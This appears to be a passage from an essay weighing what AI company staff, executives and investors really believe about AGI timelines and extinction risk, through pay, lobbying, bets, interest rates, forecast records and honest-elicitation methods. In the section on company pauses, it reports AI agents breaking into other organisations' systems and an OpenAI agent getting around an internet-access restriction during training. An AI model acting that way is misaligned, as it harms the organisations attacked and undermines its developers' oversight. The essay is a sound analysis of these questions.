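Resigning over safety can be good evidence that someone thinks the risk is high, but a person who thinks the risk is low has no comparable sacrifice to make. Each resignation over safety also lowers the average risk estimate among those who remain.

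### People who stayed

Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic while putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, which raises the average risk estimate among its staff. NDTV quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also stayed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

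Keeping a job at an AI company doesn't show that someone thinks the risk is low. In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon says researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This is the race model's reasoning applied to a career. Money is another reason to stay, and Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, gives an idea of what leaving can cost.

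Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If so, motivated reasoning may be distorting what staff believe about their rivals without changing their risk estimates. A survey limited to the probability of extinction would not detect this.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The letter could be read as a choice of money over safety.

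Money was a reason to sign, but so were loyalty to Altman, pressure from colleagues and anger at a board that had explained very little. Sutskever signed just days after voting to remove Altman. An employee who was very worried about AI might also have thought that OpenAI would be more careful as an independent company than as a department of Microsoft.

Because almost everybody signed, the signatures are weak evidence of motives. Suppose 98% of the employees who cared mostly about the share sale signed, and 88% of the others. If an employee was equally likely to belong to either group, learning that she signed would raise the probability that she cared mostly about the sale from 50% to only 53%. A researcher could compare staff who had shares to sell with recent recruits who had none, but so few people refused to sign that the comparison would probably be inconclusive.

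### What the companies gave up

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Keeping that promise could have become very expensive. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company would want to drop such a promise if it had come to think AI was safe, or if it was as worried as ever but had more rivals. The second explanation fits better with Amodei's public statements, in which he expressed more worry that year. But the change weakens the argument that Anthropic had staked its business on its fears, because a promise to pause puts a company's business at risk only if the company keeps it when the time comes.

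The pauses that summer and autumn did delay the developers' work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

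In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

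The August pause doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI much, since the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing it. Shelving GPT-6.1 was probably more expensive, because OpenAI had already paid to train a model it then couldn't sell.

Even a company that thought extinction impossible would have had good reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into other firms' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, and OpenAI also had a Senate inquiry to answer and a share sale to prepare. OpenAI's legal structure may matter too. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit is supposed to be able to halt a release, and that directors making such decisions can't consider stockholders' financial interests. A pause ordered by the committee would reflect its members' beliefs rather than Altman's.

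The pauses were also responses to things current models had just done. Someone who shared Hubinger's view that present models pose little risk could have supported all of them on security grounds. A company would give much better evidence that it feared extinction by pausing before any embarrassing incident, when the long-term danger was its only reason to pause.

### Political spending

In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI and to oppose those who don't. Its backers include Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action.

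These donations are large, but the donors may expect to make the money back. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion, so a law that reduced its value by 1% would cost him about $300 million. His support for the fund suggests that he doesn't think the laws it opposes would noticeably improve his own chances of survival. That could be because he sees little danger, considers the laws useless, or expects them to give China the lead in AI.

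Bores accuses technology companies of a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Days later, Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI voluntarily. A company that wanted to look cautious and stay free to change its mind would oppose mandatory audits and offer voluntary ones. But OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules that week, and it might prefer one federal law to fifty state ones.

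### Bets on a date

Leopold Aschenbrenner has made the best-known bet on a short timeline. He says OpenAI fired him in 2024, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He then started an investment fund with the same name, which buys shares in chip, power and infrastructure companies that would benefit if he is right. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

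His fund is reasonable evidence that he believes his essays, since he will lose money and reputation if demand for AI collapses, but it isn't conclusive because most of the money belongs to other people. At a typical hedge-fund fee of 2% a year, a manager would earn $30 million a year on $1.5 billion even if he was wrong. The essays also helped advertise the fund, which is the purpose critics say short timelines serve. Chip shares can also rise for years on demand for useful software, even if AGI never arrives.

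Aschenbrenner's essays also warned about losing control of superintelligence, so he doesn't combine a short timeline with a low risk estimate, though nobody could tell this from his portfolio. People who buy AI shares needn't be optimists. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who buy them as insurance against AI taking away their income. He had AI agents write all of the paper except the preface.

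Share sales are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that when the researcher Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, he advised his former colleagues to sell their shares if they could, because he thought the leading labs were overvalued. Someone who was sure that AGI would multiply the value of her shares within five years would be reluctant to follow this advice. But Ho worried that cheap competing models would keep the labs' revenue below their spending, which could happen even if AGI arrived that soon.

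Spending on data centres is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites work by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from this kind of spending that companies expect high economic growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. The spending can't be mere salesmanship, since the companies would lose huge sums if nobody used the data centres. But strong expected demand would be enough reason to build them, even if the companies didn't expect AGI soon. Microsoft is one of the four, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was dismissing short AGI timelines in 2023.

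### The interest-rate test

Interest rates may reveal whether investors in general expect AGI soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect to be much richer later, because they will need the money less. They also save less if they expect to be dead. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more. The simplest version of the relationship is

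*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

If *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors come to expect safe AI that raises growth to 5%, the rate rises to 6%. If they instead expect growth to stay at 2% but fear a 3% chance of extinction every year, *ρ* rises to about 4% and the interest rate is again about 6%. Someone watching the bond market therefore couldn't tell which of the two investors expected.

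Chow and colleagues set out a fuller model in an earlier blog post, in which safe AI raises growth to 30% a year and unsafe AI kills everyone. Without either kind of AI, the model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8%. A forecast with a 45% chance of such AI by 2043 raises the rate to 5.9%, and a 50% chance within about five years adds 13 percentage points. But changing the probability that the AI is unsafe from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The rate is therefore very sensitive to timelines but almost useless for measuring risk.

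The real 30-year interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By mid-July 2026 it was 3.05%, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced 30-year inflation-linked bonds in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice (2026). This rise of about 1.5 points is far smaller than the model predicts for five-year timelines, and AI may not have caused it. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the US-Iran war. If the model is right, investors as a whole don't share the timelines of the people whose companies they fund. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

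But the theory depends on assumptions that other economists dispute. Uncertainty about the future can make people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result with a model in which households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that new products could keep people wanting more money however rich they became. In that case, safe AI wouldn't raise rates, but the expectation of extinction still would.

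Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus to expect AGI sooner.

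Investors seem to react to news about AI, but it isn't clear what they conclude from it. In the simplest model, a fall in yields means they expect slower growth in consumption or consider an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible explanations, including that the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of them. If expecting AGI can lower interest rates, low rates are much weaker evidence against short timelines than they seemed in 2023.

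Andrews and Farboodi also describe a way to check whether investors are reacting to an extreme outcome. Investments would be worthless after human extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should affect all payouts due on the same date equally and leave their relative prices unchanged. However, payouts would also be worthless in an economy so rich that everyone already had all they wanted, so the test couldn't distinguish extinction from unlimited abundance.

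### Putting money on survival

Chow and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should bet that interest rates will rise. They calculate that a three-point rise in rates would cut the price of one fund of long-dated bonds by about 60%, and anyone who had bet against the fund would profit. They mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had made a bet of this kind. Christiano has also said there is a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. He could profit from his bet only if rates rose before any such catastrophe.

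People's investments can be much better evidence that they sincerely believe their AGI timelines than that they sincerely believe their low risk estimates, because an investor makes no money from being right about extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may well buy the same shares as someone who puts it at 2%.

Lenders who disagree about the risk of extinction should charge slightly different interest rates. A lender who sees a 20% chance of extinction over thirty years needs about 0.74 percentage points of extra interest a year to compensate, and one who sees a 2% chance needs about 0.07. That difference is less than half the rise in American real interest rates since 2022 and would be very hard to detect in one person's savings. People may not behave this way, though. One commenter on the blog post argued that somebody who expects doom will sensibly prepare for the outcomes in which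 she survives. Chow and colleagues found almost no data on extinction and had to rely on studies of individual lifespans. In one of these, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

Two people can bet directly on human extinction if the optimist pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists at the start of 2030. Ignoring the interest he could have earned elsewhere, Caplan should expect to profit as long as he puts the risk below 50%, so we can't tell from the bet whether his estimate is 2% or 20%.

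Stricter terms would help a little. If the pessimist repaid only $120 on a $100 loan, a lender who put the risk at 2% would expect to gain about $18, and one who put it at 20% would expect to lose $4. But to look sincere, a founder with billions of dollars at stake could easily afford to lose $4 on every $100 she lent.

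## Forecasts checked against events

People can invest their own money based on a forecast and still be wrong in the direction that suits them. If having a financial stake in AI makes people's timelines too short, they should predict events too early, and by a wider margin than people without a stake. Some forecasts by people with a stake can now be checked because the predicted dates have passed.

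### Predictions by company heads

Most predictions by company heads can't be scored because they have no deadline or don't define "AGI". The table lists well-known exceptions from Amodei, Musk and Altman, and one from Hassabis that isn't due yet. These predictions are well known partly because they were bold and because journalists like to revisit failed ones, so a complete list of these men's forecasts would probably show a better record.

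| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False for the industry, and probably for Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it | March 2026 | Not the case, but he said only "may" |
| Musk, 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | 2025 | False |
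| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | False on most readings |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Partly true |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI, meaning AI that could invent something like relativity, in three to five years | 2028–30 | Not due |

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). DX, a company that measures the productivity of software teams, asks developers how much of their finished code AI wrote without major human changes. For the last quarter of 2025, just after Amodei's deadline, DX reported 22% across 266 companies. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports 27.4% for the first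 quarter of 2026 and 51.9% for the second. These figures are developers' own estimates, but they are much too low for Amodei to have been right about the industry.

Amodei's forecast did better on Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that in October 2025 AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged (added to its shared codebase). The share was probably closer to 90% if scripts that staff run once and throw away also count. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January that the figure was between 70% and 90%. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put it above 80% of merged code in May 2026 and said that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experiments. Anthropic therefore hadn't clearly reached 90% of merged code eight months after the deadline, though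 Amodei may have been nearly right if scripts and experiments are included.

The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of little change would have been much further off than his. But he was predicting how his own staff would use his own product. He knew more about that than any outsider and could influence the result, yet his forecast was still too early.

In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. This claim is more worrying than the prediction because even an honest forecaster can be wrong about the future, whereas Amodei could have asked a colleague to look up the current figure. Redwood Research points out that he had an incentive to suggest that his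 prediction had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. But he qualified the claim when asked, and he may have been thinking of the looser measure.

Musk has moved his date repeatedly. AGIRecord, a website that logs such predictions, quotes his 2020 claim from an interview with the *New York Times*. In 2022 he said AGI would most likely arrive by 2029 (Fortune, 2022). In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than humans by the next year (Morris, 2024). Asked a month later how long it would be until AGI, he replied "Next year" (Gizmodo, 2025). By January 2026 his date was the end of 2026 or 2027. His forecast had moved back by one to two years in the 21 months since April 2024, so his predicted date was still about as far away as it had been then.

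Musk changed his AGI forecast from 2029 to 2025 after founding xAI in 2023. The change could reflect his new stake, but ChatGPT also appeared between the two forecasts, and he had already given a date of about 2025 in 2020, before he had the company. He has also predicted other technology too early, including the self-driving taxis he promised at Tesla. His temperament could explain this, although he owned Tesla shares when he made those promises.

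Altman's forecast about AI agents was so cautious that it could hardly have been wrong. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), published on an anonymous website, gives him partial credit because some companies were using agents by the end of 2025 but had not clearly changed their output. His more important prediction, that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's second term, remains open until January 2029.

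Jessica Taylor, who wrote the 2019 post about the "scam", has since scored a broader set of predictions in *2025 in AI predictions*. Of the twelve about 2025, she judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI's abilities, and the tenth, her own, underestimated language models. Several of the overestimates came from people who don't run AI companies, including an anonymous poster who expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge. The best model Taylor found had scored 37.2%.

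Taylor chose the predictions for convenience, and warns that people who make striking short-term forecasts are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. The annual State of AI Report avoids this selection problem by grading every forecast it has made. State of AI Report's *Predictions* counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses, though these grades are the report's own. None of the large developers seems to publish a similar record of its chief executive's forecasts.

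### Forecasters with less to gain

Forecasters who had less to gain from AI mostly made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and about nearer events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

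| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters, who had no special connection to AI, gave these results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more.

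AI researchers in general also expected progress later than it came. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. AI could do so by 2024 at the latest, so their forecast was at least three years too late. Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic was off by less than a year on the loose measure and possibly not much more than a year on the strict one. But the two forecasts addressed different questions, and his covered only months, which left less room for a large error.

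More recent panels have made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular AI panel expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the institute's median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader objected that the score was based on only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than that total.

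The panel's next estimate also soon looked too cautious. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

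80,000 Hours judges that company leaders have been too optimistic but "among the most right about recent progress". It expects advances in AI to come later than they say, perhaps by only a few years. I think that judgment is about right for progress so far, but 80,000 Hours compares broad impressions rather than answers to the same questions. The leaders' most important claim, that AGI is close, is also still mostly untested.

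An outsider did better than an insider on one question where their forecasts can be compared directly. Redwood Research's author had predicted that Amodei would be wrong about code and, by his own estimate, gave the actual outcome a little more than twice the probability Amodei did. He also puts the chance of AI taking over within ten years at about 20%, so his scepticism about Amodei's date didn't come from thinking AI was harmless.

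### What an accurate record shows

Commercial incentives are most useful as an explanation when a forecast turns out to be wrong. If a founder predicts a milestone in five years and it takes six, the actual pace of the technology explains most of her forecast, and her financial interest is needed to explain only the one-year error. Critics therefore have less reason to cite company heads' shareholdings when their forecasts of progress prove roughly right.

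But a biased forecaster can be right by luck. Suppose the evidence in 2022 justified a 25% chance that AI would pass some test by 2025, and Mara's stake raised her estimate to 60%. If AI passes, she looks better than an unbiased colleague who said 25%. Under the squared-error penalty described earlier, her penalty is 0.16 and his is 0.56. A hundred independent questions of this kind would make her bias obvious, because about 25 of the events would happen and her average penalty would be 0.31 against his 0.19.

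Forecasters cannot be tested on a hundred independent questions about AI. Larger models improved at mathematics, reading and general knowledge at about the same time, so someone who expected scaling to work would have been right about all of them for the same reason. Four correct forecasts of this kind may be little more evidence of forecasting skill than one.

The 2022 tournament also covered clean energy, where experts overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did in both energy and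 AI, but they were more accurate only in AI. Their optimism alone was therefore not enough to tell in 2022 whose forecasts would be closer.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That may be true, but a written list of forecasts with probabilities would let other people check it.

### Why survival says so little about risk

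Timelines can be tested before AGI arrives, because someone who expects it in five years should also expect particular developments within one or two. Evidence from such tests can add up quickly. If the tournament's four AI results had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, so the real ratio is much smaller, but it still favours the experts.

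Compare that with a test of risk estimates. One forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe within five years, and another gives 10%. Five years pass safely. The first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 99% and the second gave it 90%, so the likelihood ratio is only

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

A listener who had thought them equally likely to be right should now be 52% confident in the first. If both repeated their estimates for each later five-year period, the listener would need about 31 safe periods, or 155 years, to become 95% confident.

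A catastrophe would favour the pessimist's forecast by ten to one. But if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to observe it, so people can only ever observe that it hasn't happened, which slightly favours the optimist. If Mara's stake has lowered her estimate from 10% to 1%, each safe year will seem to confirm that she was right to worry less.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. We can therefore infer very little from Amodei's forecasting record on code about whether his 25% estimate is too high or too low, or from Huang's record on chips about whether he is right to dismiss extinction.

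### Ways to get honest estimates

If events can't show who is right about risk, researchers can still try to find out what people really think. Economists and psychologists have devised several ways to do this, but most deal with lying rather than self-deception, which is harder to address.

The most familiar way is to pay people by a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honesty, such as the Brier score. Suppose an engineer at Mara's company thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI agent will cause at least $100 million of damage within a year. She receives $100, minus $100 times the square of her error. If she reports 10%, she gets $99 if nothing happens and $19 if the incident occurs, or $91 on average. If she reports 2%, she gets $99.96 or $3.96, which averages $90.36, so understating the danger costs her 64 cents on average.

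A maximum payment of $100 for accuracy is enough to encourage Mara to be honest if she has nothing to gain by lying, but it would have almost no effect on what she says in public. If her company gains $1 million when she says 2% instead of the 10% she believes, the maximum payment would have to be about $156 million before honesty paid better.

The rule also fails for extinction, because she can collect only if she survives. She would then earn $99 for honestly reporting 10%, $99.96 for reporting 2%, and the full $100 for reporting zero. The payment would therefore encourage everyone to report zero risk.

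Anonymous surveys remove the gain from lying. Employees may doubt that a survey is anonymous, but an old technique can protect them even if it isn't. Each person rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one or a two answers "yes" to the question "Is your risk estimate above 10%?", whatever they think, and everyone else answers truthfully. A manager who saw one person's "yes" couldn't be sure whether it was that person's view or the result of the die. If half of the staff say yes, about a third of the staff did so because of the die, and the remaining sixth did so truthfully. Since two thirds of the staff were answering truthfully, about 25% of employees hold an estimate above 10%. This would work for several hundred engineers but not for five chief executives, because in such a small group the share who roll a one or a two could be far from a third.

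Reciprocal scoring, which the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a way to score forecasts on questions whose answers nobody will be able to check. It divides forecasters into groups and pays each person for predicting another group's median answer. If everyone expects the others to reason carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same. But Mara could correctly predict that outsiders would say 12% without revealing that she privately agreed. And if every group consisted of company staff, the method would reward them for reproducing any bias they shared.

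The institute similarly asks members of its AI panel what share of the panel will choose each description of AI progress in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* argues that a predicted share isn't a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress should answer 30% whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that share. The panel's 23% for rapid progress may therefore be partly a forecast of how members will vote rather than a probability of rapid progress.

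The Bayesian truth serum, published by the psychologist Dražen Prelec in 2004, doesn't need an outcome either. People give their own answer and guess what percentage of people will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn points. Suppose 30% of staff say that their risk estimate is above 10%, but the typical guess was 15%. Each of them earns log₂(0.30/0.15), or one point. The others each lose about 0.28 points, because 70% gave their answer and the typical guess was 85%.

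The method works because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who is secretly worried therefore expects the group to underestimate how many colleagues are worried, and so expects to earn more by admitting it. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same assumptions about what people think, which may not hold in a company where some staff talk about extinction and others never do. The guesses could still be useful. If staff predicted that 40% of their colleagues were above 10% but only 15% admitted it, that would support Coxon's claim that people express more fear in private.

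All these methods are designed to measure what a person believes, so if Mara has talked herself down from 10% to 2%, they will all produce an estimate of 2%. Higher pay for accuracy may not help much, since Mayraz found no sign that it reduced wishful thinking.

Questions about near-term incidents are more likely to reduce motivated reasoning. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said in 2025 that AI capable of causing billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive that year. Taylor found no strong sign that it had. Someone whose fear of catastrophe rested on that forecast should have become a little less worried. A developer who confidently ruled out smaller incidents, such as an agent attacking another company unprompted, would have had to reconsider in July 2026.

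The test is stronger if people say in advance how much an incident would change their mind. Suppose Mara puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, and the chance of a certain incident this year at 20%. If she says the incident would raise her risk estimate to 6%, then a year without it should lower her estimate to 1%, because

0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 1% = 2%

If the incident happens and she still says 2%, she has broken a rule she set before she knew which answer would suit her. She may have a good reason, but it will have to be one she didn't think of beforehand, and she may notice herself looking for it. Repeating the exercise every few months would give her feedback, which she could never get from extinction itself.

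The incidents have to be relevant to the danger, and people disagree about which ones are. A year with few incidents need not reassure Hubinger, who worries about future models. An optimist could accept that agents will break into computers every month and still doubt that any of them could kill everyone. Forecasters would also have to agree on the questions before the year began, and the companies would have to report the incidents, including those only they know about.
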